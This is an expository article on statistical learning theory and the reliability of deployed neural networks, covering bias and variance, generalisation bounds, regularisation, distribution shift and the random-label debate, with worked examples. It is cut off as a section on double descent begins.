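# Bias, variance, regularisation and distribution shift: what statistical learning theory says about the reliability of deployed neural networks

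## What the theory promises, and on what condition

Statistical learning theory sets out mathematical conditions under which a rule fitted to a finite sample also works on new cases. It began in Russia in the 1960s, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf recount in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), and became popular in the 1990s together with the support vector machine, a pattern-recognition method that grew out of it. Its results apply in principle to neural networks, the models behind most current AI. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. Training usually starts from random weights and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the average error on the training examples.

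People who deploy a neural network want it to be reliable, not just to score well on familiar data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, defines reliability as the capacity to perform intended functions accurately, consistently and robustly, especially under distribution shift. Distribution shift is any difference between the source of the training examples and the source of the inputs the network receives in use. Classical theory has theorems about accuracy when the two sources are the same. When they differ, it mostly offers a way to break the network's error into parts.

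### Risk and its stand-in

Suppose the task is to label photographs as "cat" or "not cat". The theory treats each photograph x and its correct label y as a random draw from a joint probability distribution p(x, y). A loss function assigns a number to each prediction according to how wrong it is. The simplest choice for classification is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and the usual choice for predicting quantities is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. A model's risk is its expected loss on a new example. Computing the risk requires p, which is unknown, so training uses the empirical risk, the average loss on the training sample. The generalisation gap is the risk minus the empirical risk.

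A model with a small gap can still have a high risk. A program that labels photographs by tossing a coin is wrong about half the time on both the training sample and new photographs, so its gap is close to zero. On some tasks, no model can achieve a low risk. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of guessing a person's sex from height. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, the best possible rule is still wrong for 40% of people of that height.

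The i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption links the sample to the risk. Under this assumption, all examples, old and new, are drawn independently from one distribution. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf stress that the theory needs little else. The distribution can have any shape and some of the labels can be wrong, but the draws must be independent and the distribution must not change. Handwritten digits from many different writers come close enough to independent draws. The assumption fails in drug discovery because testing a compound is expensive, so chemists choose carefully which ones to test, and the labelled compounds are not a random sample of all compounds.

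### Bias and variance

Under squared loss, a few lines of algebra split the risk into parts with different causes. Fix an input x. Let g(x) be the average of y among all cases with that input, which is the best prediction anyone could make. Let f(x) be the prediction of a model trained on a randomly drawn training set, and let m(x) be the average of f(x) over all the training sets of that size that one might have drawn. Then

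y − f(x) = [y − g(x)] + [g(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − f(x)].

Now square both sides and average, over the new label and over training sets. The bracket y − g(x) averages to zero and is independent of the training set. The bracket m(x) − f(x) averages to zero by the definition of m. The bracket between them is a constant. So every cross-product vanishes, and what remains is

E[(y − f(x))²] = E[(y − g(x))²] + (m(x) − g(x))² + E[(f(x) − m(x))²].

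The right-hand side consists of noise, squared bias and variance. Noise is the variation in outcomes that no model can predict. Bias is the error of the method's average prediction over possible training samples. Variance measures how much predictions vary around that average from one training sample to another. Averaging over x splits the whole risk into the same three parts.

A neural network's predictions vary with its random starting weights as well as with its training sample. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (Neal, Mittal and colleagues, 2018) therefore divides the variance into a share due to the sample and a share due to the optimisation. A classifier's error rate does not split cleanly into bias and variance, so the paper measures both on the squared error of the network's class scores and proves that the error rate is at most four times that squared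 error.

### One number, estimated from four observations

The smallest example that shows the trade-off has no inputs at all. The task is to estimate a quantity whose true mean is 2 from four independent observations, each with noise of variance 4. The average of the four is right on average and has variance 4/4 = 1. Consider estimates of the form c times that average. The average estimate is then 2c, so the squared bias is 4(1 − c)², the variance is c², and

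error = 4(1 − c)² + c².

With c = 1, the estimate is the plain average and its error is 1.00, all of it variance. With c = 0.8, the squared bias is 0.16 and the variance is 0.64, so the error is 0.80, the lowest for any c. With c = 0.5, the error is 1.00 + 0.25 = 1.25, which is worse than the plain average. Shrinking the estimate towards zero adds bias but reduces variance, and up to a point this lowers the total error.

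Shrinking the average is a simple example of regularisation, which is anything that makes training prefer some solutions to others that fit the data equally well or better. The plain average fits the four observations better than any other single number, but the shrunken estimate predicts better.

Now suppose the true mean in deployment is 4, but the four observations still come from the old source. With c = 0.8, the average estimate is 1.6, the squared bias is (4 − 1.6)² = 5.76, and the variance is still 0.64. The error has risen from 0.80 to 6.40, entirely because of bias. A larger sample from the old source would reduce the variance but not the bias. The plain average does better here, with an error of 4 + 1 = 5.00, because the mean moved away from zero while shrinkage pulls the estimate towards it. If the mean had moved to 1 instead, the shrunken estimate would have had an error of 1.00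 and the plain average 2.00. We cannot tell from the original four observations which way the mean will move.

### The U-shaped curve

Flexible models have less bias because they can approximate more functions, and one expects them to have more variance because they also fit chance patterns in the sample. If squared bias falls and variance rises as models grow, their sum follows a U-shaped curve, and the best model is of intermediate size. Smaller models underfit, and larger ones overfit.

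Statisticians knew about the trade-off between bias and variance well before Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat applied it to neural networks in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992). Their summary, "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance," became a maxim of the field. In one experiment, the task was to tell which side of a sine curve a point lay on. They drew 100 training sets of 100 points each, fitted a model to each set, and computed the average and spread of the predictions. For the nearest-neighbour method, which predicts by averaging the labels of the k closest training points, bias rose and variance fell as k grew. The best k was two or three with clean labels, but eight or nine when random perturbation made the labels near the curve ambiguous, because averaging more labels reduces the effect of noise. Neural networks also did better on the ambiguous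 task when they were simpler. The best network had 15 hidden units (the units between input and output) on the clean task and only one on the ambiguous task.

Their other task used 1,200 digits handwritten by 12 people, as 16-by-16-pixel images with a fifth of the pixels flipped at random to make the problem harder. Nearest neighbours and a related smoothing method again showed the expected trade-off between bias and variance. For the neural networks, Geman and colleagues reported that bias fell and variance rose with the number of hidden units, but that variance dipped among the largest networks. They attributed the dip to incomplete convergence and to their decision to stop training early.

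Neal and colleagues re-examined these plots and concluded that the network experiments do not support the claim made for them. The evidence is good for nearest neighbours and smoothing, but for networks it was weak from the start. The largest network had 24 hidden units, or about 6,400 weights by a simple count, and was trained on 200 digits with ten target values each. It was probably already overparameterised, meaning that it had more adjustable parameters than it needed to fit the training data exactly. Later researchers found that test error can fall a second time as models grow in this region, a pattern known as double descent.

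Geman and colleagues concluded from the dilemma that the neural networks of their day were largely inadequate for hard problems of perception. They argued that faster hardware would not help, because a learner without built-in assumptions needs impossibly many examples, and proposed designing the right biases into the machine. Deep networks have since become the standard tool for vision and language, so the forecast was wrong as stated. The underlying argument is harder to dismiss, because modern networks may have useful biases that nobody designed on purpose.

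### Guarantees that hold for every model in a class

Bias and variance describe averages over hypothetical training sets. But a practitioner has one training set and one model, and wants a bound on that model's risk.

If a function is chosen before the sample is drawn, its losses on the sample are independent draws, and their average approaches the risk at a known rate. This argument fails for a trained function, because the function depends on the same examples used to assess it. Suppose 1,000 rules each guess labels by coin toss, and the sample has ten examples with two possible labels. The chance that at least one rule gets all ten right is about 62%. If training selects that rule, its empirical risk is zero, but its risk is one half.

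The classical solution is uniform convergence, which requires that, with high probability, empirical risk is close to risk for every function in the class at once. The guarantee then covers whichever function training picks. If the class is finite, we can divide the permitted probability of failure among the candidates, and the margin of error grows only with the logarithm of their number. Neural networks have continuous weights, so the class is infinite and we need another measure of its size.

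Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis measured the capacity of a class of yes-or-no rules by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can shatter. A class shatters a set if, for every way of labelling the points, some rule in the class produces that labelling. Straight lines in a plane can shatter three points that are not all in a row, but they cannot shatter any set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that finite VC dimension is enough for uniform convergence, a theorem restated in *On Reductions and Representations of Learning Problems in Euclidean Spaces* (2024). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between risk and empirical risk is below a constant times √((VC − log δ)/n), where VC is the VC dimension and n is the number of training examples.

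VC dimension is different from parameter count. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* notes that some classes have a single parameter and infinite VC dimension; the standard example is a sine wave of adjustable frequency. The same overview points out that because the bounds hold for any distribution, they describe the worst one, and convergence in practice is often much faster. Geman and colleagues had already found the sample sizes derived from such arguments prohibitively large.

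The standard bound on the gap between training and test error is too loose to be useful for modern networks. Nagarajan's thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives it as roughly √(p/m), for p parameters and m training examples. With a million parameters and 50,000 examples, the bound is about 4.5, constants aside, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. A bound this large leaves the success of such networks unexplained, but it is not evidence that they will fail. The same networks have enough capacity to fit randomly assigned labels with no training errors.

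### Ways of holding a model back

The U-shaped test-error curve and the generalisation bounds both lead to the classical advice to limit how closely a model can fit its training data. Practitioners can choose a smaller model, but more often they keep the large one and regularise it.

Weight decay adds a penalty to the training objective, usually a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights, so that training favours large weights only when they reduce the error by more than they add to the penalty. In the example with four observations, minimising the sum of squared errors plus λ times the squared estimate gives the sample average multiplied by 4/(4 + λ). Setting λ = 1 therefore gives the factor of 0.8 that did best in that example, and λ = 4 gives the factor of 0.5 that shrank the estimate too much. With n observations the factor is n/(n + λ), so the penalty has less effect as n grows.

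Early stopping ends training before the fit is complete. In the same example, gradient descent that starts from zero and covers a tenth of the remaining distance at each step reaches 0.79 times the sample average after 15 steps. Stopping there gives nearly the same estimate as setting λ to 1. Geman and colleagues found that, in a digit-reading network with only four hidden units, total error was lowest after about 100 passes and then rose while the fit to the training data kept improving.

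Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, so the network cannot depend on any one unit or on a precise combination of several. The trained model behaves somewhat like an average of many smaller networks. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples (mirrored, cropped or recoloured) and keeps their labels. This assumes that the changes do not affect the correct label, which is true of mirrored cat pictures but not of handwriting, where a mirrored "b" looks like a "d".

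All of these methods have a strength to set, and the data can help to set it. For each candidate strength, cross-validation trains on all the examples but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for every example. It then keeps the strength with the lowest average error. That choice is tuned to the training distribution, as c = 0.8 was. Regularisation can also be implicit, meaning that the architecture or the optimiser favours some solutions over others without an added penalty. Many researchers now study this to explain why very large networks predict well.

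### The held-out test

One guarantee avoids the whole problem of model size. Set some examples aside, finish training without them, and then measure the error on them. The model is by now a fixed function, so its losses on the fresh examples are independent draws with the risk as their mean. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded random quantities, says that for n such draws between 0 and 1 the chance of the average missing the mean by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Set that chance to 5% and solve:

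ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n).

For n = 10,000 this gives 0.0136, so accuracy measured on 10,000 fresh test examples lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy, with 95% confidence. The formula does not depend on the number of parameters, the VC dimension or how training went, so it applies equally to a straight line and a network with a trillion weights.

Halving the margin of error takes four times the data. According to *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019), a margin of ten points at 95% confidence needs 185 examples, and a margin of one point at 99% confidence needs 26,492. The margin also applies only to accuracy averaged over all the test examples. If 100 of the 10,000 test examples are of some rare kind, accuracy on that kind is known only to within about 14 points, and a model could do badly on it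 with little effect on the average.

Reusing the test set weakens the guarantee, because a model chosen for its test score is no longer independent of the test data, as Hardt and Recht explain in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). If k models are fixed beforehand, the margin of error grows like √(log k / n), according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), so testing 100 models on 10,000 examples widens it only from 1.4 points to about 2. If each new model is instead built using earlier scores, the distortion can in the worst case reach the order of √(k/n), which is ten points for the same numbers.

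Nagarajan raises a different objection, that the held-out bound certifies that a model generalises but does not explain why. This is a fair scientific criticism, but it hardly matters to someone deciding whether to use the model. For them, the important condition is that the "fresh" test examples come from the source that the model will face in use. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, observe that developers often take this for granted, even for machines that will work in open and changing surroundings. This is called the closed-world assumption.

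### Three ways for the source to change

The joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x)·p(y|x) = p(y)·p(x|y), and researchers sort shifts by which factor moves.

Under covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes while p(y|x), the relation of label to input, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The causes they list include fog thicker than the designers expected and a software module that interprets Fahrenheit readings as Celsius. The correct answer for each image has not changed, but the model now receives more of the images on which it was weak. Suppose it errs on 2% of day images and 30% of night images. If 5% of the training distribution is night, the risk is 3.4%. If half of the deployment distribution is night, the risk rises to 16%, even though the model is the same.

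In label shift, the frequencies of the labels, p(y), change, while the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, an inspection system trained on data in which half the parts were faulty might flag 90% of faulty parts and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones. On a production line where 5% of parts are faulty, its accuracy is still 90%, but only about a third of the parts it flags are faulty. Its usefulness is now questionable, since a rule that passed every part without inspection would be right 95% of the time. Hodge and colleagues also count the arrival of a new class as label shift.

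In concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. Hodge and colleagues have in mind labels whose definition changes as knowledge advances. This is the most damaging kind of shift for a fitted model, because the relation it learned no longer holds and a monitor that checks only the inputs will not detect the change.

Actual shifts often combine more than one type. A self-driving car built for American roads and exported to Britain encounters different weather and vehicles, and a road layout in which the same view requires a different manoeuvre. The estimation example has no inputs, so the change in its mean from 2 to 4 can be called either label shift or concept shift.

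### An account of deployment error

With these definitions, the error of a deployed model splits into three terms:

deployment error = training error + generalisation gap + shift gap.

Training error is the empirical risk. The generalisation gap is the risk on the training distribution minus the empirical risk. The shift gap is the risk on the deployment distribution minus the risk on the training distribution, and it can be negative if deployment is easier than training. These three terms add up to the deployment risk without any assumptions, because the intermediate quantities cancel. We can compute the training error directly. Uniform convergence gives a loose bound on the generalisation gap, and a held-out test from the training distribution gives a good estimate of the sum of training error and generalisation gap. Neither gives any information about the shift gap, which requires labelled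 examples from deployment or an assumption about how the two distributions are related.

The figures below give the four-observation example in full. They are averages over repeated samples of four, and the losses are for predicting a new observation, so each total includes the unavoidable noise of 4.

| Shrinkage c | Training error | Generalisation gap | Shift gap (mean moves from 2 to 4) | Deployment error |
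|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.8 | 3.20 | 1.60 | 5.60 | 10.40 |
| 0.5 | 4.25 | 1.00 | 8.00 | 13.25 |

More shrinkage raises the training error and narrows the generalisation gap. On the training distribution, risk is lowest at c = 0.8, where it is 4.80, compared with 5.00 and 5.25 for the other two values. In deployment, the unregularised average (c = 1) has the lowest risk. Unlimited observations from the old source would bring the generalisation gap to zero in every row, but the shift gap would remain. It would be 5.60 if c stayed at 0.8, and 4.00 if c rose to 1 as the sample grew.

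## Networks that memorise random labels

Classical theory tries to bound the generalisation gap, one of the three terms in a deployed model's error. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed with a simple experiment how little we can learn from those bounds about image networks. They trained ordinary networks on photographs with correct labels, then on the same photographs with random labels. The networks fitted both sets of labels almost perfectly. They therefore had the capacity to memorise the whole training set, yet what they learned from the correct labels carried over to new photographs.

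### Fitting labels that mean nothing

The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels and belonging to one of ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Random relabelling destroys any connection between an image and its label, so a network trained on random labels should get no more than about 10% of the test images right. The table gives accuracies in per cent for networks trained without weight decay or data augmentation.

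| Network | Weights | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

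Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The perceptrons connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next.

Zhang and colleagues did not need to change the learning rate to train networks on random labels, although they had expected such labels to disrupt training. Training took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels, and did so faster than with randomly labelled real images, perhaps because random images differ more from one another. On ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels.

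Zhang and colleagues also replaced each CIFAR-10 label with a random class with probability p, for values of p from 0 to 1. The networks reached 100% training accuracy at every value of p. Test error rose steadily with p and reached 90% when all the labels were random. At intermediate values, the networks memorised many wrong labels but still used the pattern in the correct ones.

Explicit regularisation accounts for only part of the networks' accuracy on true labels. With weight decay and augmentation by random cropping, Inception reached 89.05% on the CIFAR-10 test set, against 85.75% with neither. Weight decay alone gave 86.03% and augmentation alone 89.31%, so nearly all of the small difference came from augmentation. Regularisation made a much larger difference on ImageNet, where test accuracy fell by 18 points, from 77.84% with augmentation, weight decay and dropout to 59.80% with none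 of them. Random guessing would score 0.1% there, so the unregularised network had still learned a great deal. Regularisers also did not reliably prevent memorisation. AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels, but the ImageNet network with weight decay and dropout fitted 91.18% of them.

### Why capacity bounds give no information

A classical uniform-convergence bound has the same value for every data distribution, so it must be at least as large as the gap between training and test accuracy on any of them. On photographs with random labels, Inception's gap was about 90 points. The bound for correctly labelled photographs must therefore also be at least about 90 points, although the actual gap there was about 14.

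The standard measures of capacity lead to the same result. Rademacher complexity, a common alternative to VC dimension, measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. To compute it, one labels each training input +1 or −1 at random, finds the function in the class that agrees best with those labels, and averages its agreement over many random labellings, counting perfect agreement as 1 and chance agreement as 0. A class that can fit any labelling scores 1, the maximum, so the resulting bound on the error rate is at least 1.

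Zhang and colleagues proved that a suitable two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n distinct inputs of d numbers each. They cropped the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to 28 by 28 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so d is 2,352 and about 102,000 weights are enough, a sixteenth of the number in their Inception network. This class of networks shatters the training images, so its VC dimension is at least 50,000 and the term √(VC/n) in the bound is at least 1.

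In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a philosophical analysis of this debate, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out a limit that applies whenever labels are noisy. Suppose there are ten classes and the source replaces one label in five with a random class. A tenth of the replacements are right by luck, so 18% of labels are wrong, and every predictor errs on at least 18% of new examples from that source. A network that fits its training labels exactly has zero empirical risk, so the gap between its training error and its error on new examples is at least 18 points no matter how much data it has, and no bound on the gap that shrinks to zero with more data can hold for this network.

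One way to try to tighten a uniform convergence bound is to leave out the functions that a network could represent but that training never produces. This has to be done separately for each distribution, because training on random labels does produce functions that memorise them. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) restricted the set of functions as far as possible. They constructed settings, including a linear classifier and a wide network trained by gradient descent, in which all the classifiers that training produces have a risk below some small ε. Even over this set, uniform convergence gives a bound no better than 1 − ε.

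The reason is that the method of proof requires a single sample to be representative for every classifier in the set at once. In these settings, for a typical sample, the set contains a classifier, trained on other data, that gets nearly all of that sample wrong although it errs on hardly any of the distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter describe the decision boundaries as mostly simple, with microscopic complexities. The classifier trained on a given sample predicts well, but the proof has to account for all the others too.

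They also measured how published bounds change with the number of training examples m. For five-layer networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, test error fell roughly as m to the power −0.43, while the bounds grew as m to the power 0.68. Ten times more data would cut the error by a factor of 2.7 but make the bounds almost five times larger. The bounds grew because they depend on norms of the weights, which increased with m. The mismatch was smaller with larger training batches, and the proofs do not cover explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Within those limits, the result is a serious problem for attempts to save uniform convergence by accounting for which solutions the optimiser tends to find.

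### Bounds based on description length

Some older bounds depend on the function that training returns and not on the size of the class. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, bases his reply to Zhang and colleagues on them. The simplest is the countable-hypothesis bound. Before seeing any data, give each function h in a countable list a positive weight P(h), so that the weights sum to at most 1. Then, for losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the list satisfies

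risk(h) ≤ empirical risk(h) + √((log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of training examples and the logarithms are natural.

The proof starts with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that one fixed function's risk exceeds its empirical risk by more than ε to exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ·P(h) for each function h and solving for ε gives the square root above. The failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for all the functions at once, including the one that training picks. The bound is valid even if the weights P(h) are implausible, though a bad choice makes it loose.

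One way to set the weights is to fix a compression scheme in advance and give each function the weight 2^(−b), where b is the size of its compressed file in bits. No file may be the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights at or below 1 and adds only a few bits. Then log 1/P(h) is b·log 2, or about 0.69 per bit.

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training examples. With δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 2,000 bytes has b = 16,000, so the square root is √((11,090 + 3)/100,000), or about 0.33. If the compressed network makes no errors on the training data, its risk is at most 33%, however many weights it had before compression. A 10-megabyte file has 80 million bits, and the formula gives about 23.5, which is useless as a bound on an error rate. The bound drops below 1 only when the file is smaller than about 18 kilobytes, or 2.9 bits per training example.

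Unlike capacity bounds, this one distinguishes random labels from true ones. Writing down 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes 50,000 × log₂10 bits, nearly 21 kilobytes, and no scheme fixed in advance can do better on average. A network that reproduces all of those labels contains that information, so its file is at least about that long. The bound then exceeds 1, which is consistent with the network's risk of 0.9. A much shorter file may exist for a network that reproduces the true labels.

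If one label in five is random, a network that fits all the labels exactly has to store about 1.25 bits of noise per example, or 7.8 kilobytes in total. The bound then cannot fall below about 0.66, although the best achievable error on such labels is 0.18. Memorised noise makes the file larger even where it hardly harms predictions, so in this form the bound does little to explain why fitting noisy data exactly can be harmless.

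### Guarantees for actual networks

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the same idea from one function to a probability distribution Q over functions. They replace log 1/P(h) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q is from the prior distribution P, chosen beforehand. If many nearby settings of the network's weights predict equally well, Q can spread over all of them, and the divergence is small because the weights don't have to be specified precisely.

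*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gives error bounds below 100%, which researchers call non-vacuous, for networks with millions of weights trained on tens of thousands of examples. The networks were stochastic, meaning they drew their weights at random from a distribution Q for each prediction, and Dziugaite and Roy searched for the Q with the best bound. On a two-class version of MNIST, the error bound was 16.1%.

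Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, set out to make networks as compressible as possible. They trained far fewer numbers than the network has weights, with each number moving all the weights together along a fixed random direction. They then rounded these numbers to a few levels and encoded the result. Their best MNIST network took up 0.38 kilobytes and had an error bound of 11.6%.

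For CIFAR-10, Wilson cites an error of at most 16.6% with 95% confidence, but this bound uses weights P that depend on the data. Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on one part of the training set, chose P to give high weight to functions close to that network, and applied the bound to the remaining examples. Almost all of the learning took place before the bound applied. They say that such a bound amounts to a held-out test and does not explain generalisation. When P did not depend on any data, the bound was 58.2%, or 35.1% for a network pretrained on ImageNet.

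A held-out test gives a much tighter guarantee, bounding the error of the unregularised Inception network below about 16%. The 58.2% bound is interesting because it uses only the training data and still excludes most of the failure that capacity bounds allow. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels, the bound rose to 100%. When they shuffled the pixels instead, convolutional networks became much less compressible and lost their advantage over perceptrons, which do not use the arrangement of the pixels.

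Similar bounds now exist for language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first ones, for models with up to nearly a billion parameters. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) reports that these bounds needed such extreme compression that the compressed models wrote poor text. It treats each token as a data point, instead of each document, and uses mathematics that allows tokens to depend on those before them. Counting tokens makes n far larger, so much milder compression is enough to give non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters.

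*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies language models whose size and training data grow together in the proportion that makes best use of computing power. The number of parameters per token stays constant, but larger models lose less accuracy when their weights are rounded and their losses vary less, so the bounds tighten with scale. This is good evidence that description length is a useful quantity. It is less directly relevant to the random-label puzzle because, as Wilson notes, many language models are not overparameterised.

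### Does generalisation need rethinking?

Wilson argues that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". His main idea is soft inductive bias, which means allowing a very flexible class of functions but preferring some to others that fit the data equally well. Classical advice is to restrict the class instead.

Wilson's simplest example is a polynomial of high degree, fitted with a penalty that grows with the power of x. If the penalty factor doubles with each power, a coefficient of 1 on x adds 2 to the penalty and the same coefficient on x¹⁰ adds 1,024. The good fit with the smallest penalty is therefore a straight line when the data lie on one. The polynomial can still use its high powers to pass through every point when the data are pure noise, provided the loss puts enough weight on fitting them. Wilson shows a polynomial of degree 150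 that does both. In a comparison over several tasks and sample sizes, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 did as well as or better than both an unpenalised one and a quadratic.

He also revisits the experiment with partly random labels, using a Gaussian process, an older statistical method that is very flexible but favours smooth functions. It fits all the altered CIFAR-10 labels, and its test accuracy declines gradually as more labels are altered, as it does with neural networks. So the behaviour Zhang and colleagues found is not unique to neural networks.

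Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had found "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple". They kept that position in an extended version of the paper in 2021, and added that a good measure must give different values for natural and random labels. Wilson replies that Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a function, is such a measure, and that compression bounds meet the requirement. The shuffled-label result of Lotfi and colleagues supports him. He is also right that the mathematics is old. Sterkenburg and colleagues disagree with the conclusion he draws from his countable-hypothesis bound, but they identify the bound as essentially a textbook result.

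Others still call for new theory. Johannsen (2026) does so in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, based on small experiments. Networks cut to 10% of their weights and retrained from their original starting values came within 1.15 percentage points of the full network. That result fits Wilson's view at least as well, since it suggests that large networks can find solutions with much shorter descriptions.

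Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a deeper objection. The classical theorems link good generalisation to the simplicity of a class of functions, whereas the new explanations rely on the simplicity of a single function. How simple a single function is depends on the language used to describe it, so the same function can compress to a short file under one scheme and a long file under another.

The countable-hypothesis bound gives a small margin to any function that had a high weight before anyone saw the data, even if the function is not simple. If we list 1,000 functions in advance, each as complicated as we like, and give them equal weight, the margin for any of them with 50,000 examples is about one percentage point. The bound therefore explains generalisation only with an extra premise, that functions which fit natural data tend to be short in the chosen code. Lotfi and colleagues supply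 this premise when they appeal to the large amount of structure in real datasets.

### Why training finds compressible solutions

A bound computed after training takes the network's compressed size as an input, so it cannot explain why training found a compressible network. It shows that a network that fits the data and has a short description probably has low risk on the training distribution. Whether those two conditions hold has to be checked for each network and dataset. The networks used for the 2022 bounds satisfied them partly because the researchers changed the training procedure to make the networks compressible. Those bounds cover the compressed networks, not the ones that ordinary training produces.

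The same paper reports that its bounds are tighter for networks with fewer parameters, although larger networks usually predict better. This is hard to reconcile with Wilson's claim that larger networks have shorter descriptions. Lotfi and colleagues suspected that better compression methods might reverse the result, and in their 2023 work on language models, the larger models were more compressible. It is still unsettled whether the same holds for image networks.

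In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) tested the fragility of many generalisation measures, which are computed from trained networks. Reducing the learning rate of one common optimiser from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm, one of these measures, by a factor of about a million while test error barely changed. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but gave almost the same values for MNIST, a set of clothing images and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is much harder. They also argue that the tightest compression bounds fail in both components, the training error and the complexity term. A measure with these faults may still yield a valid bound, but it is unlikely to have identified the cause of good generalisation.

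Zhang and Louis had more success with a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that randomly chosen weights fit the training set. The bound does not use the trained weights. It ranked the three datasets correctly by difficulty and rose smoothly as the researchers corrupted more labels. It also suggests that training may find good functions because most weight settings that fit natural data predict well, so almost any search would reach one. However, the bound does not account for the optimiser, and as computed it cannot capture how a network's internal features change during training.

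Wilson favours a similar explanation. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a network with low training loss. That network predicted about as well as one trained in the usual way. He concludes that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples, can help but is not necessary. The 2022 bounds are consistent with this: for one CIFAR-10 network, the bound was 74.68% with stochastic gradient descent and 75.3% when each step used the whole training set.

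This shifts the question from the optimiser to the match between architecture and data, specifically why the functions that are common among random networks also describe photographs. Wilson argues that both networks and naturally occurring data are biased towards low Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues think a general claim that the world is simple explains little. They suggest looking at how people select, standardise and label data, since this work may create simple patterns that a network can find. If they are right, a change in how data are collected could remove some of those patterns, and this loss could not be predicted from any bound on the generalisation gap.

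Wilson is right that the random-label experiment refuted no theorem and that an old bound handles it. But the bound explains less than the word "explain" in the title of the 2022 paper suggests, and Wilson himself lists many open problems. He does not claim to know why neural networks are so efficient at learning representations, which are internal features that make inputs similar when they are alike in ways that matter for a task. He also says that mode connectivity, one of the distinctive features of deep networks, needs more study. Separately trained networks are joined by paths through weight space along which training loss stays close to zero, though the networks on the path make different predictions. He says that researchers are at an early stage in understanding how scale affects implicit regularisation, and he calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger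 bias towards compressible solutions. One clue he offers comes from linear regression, where adding parameters beyond the number of data points increasingly favours solutions with small weights.

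## Linear regression with more parameters than data

Linear regression predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of input features, so it has one parameter per feature. It is simple enough that we can write an exact formula for its error at every model size, including sizes large enough to fit the training data perfectly. We can use it to check whether extra parameters favour small weights, as Wilson suggests, and to see when small weights help.

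### A second descent

The U-shaped curve of classical theory describes models below the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit its training data exactly. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues also measured test error above the threshold. The error peaked near the threshold and then fell again as the model grew. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) credits them with the name "double descent".

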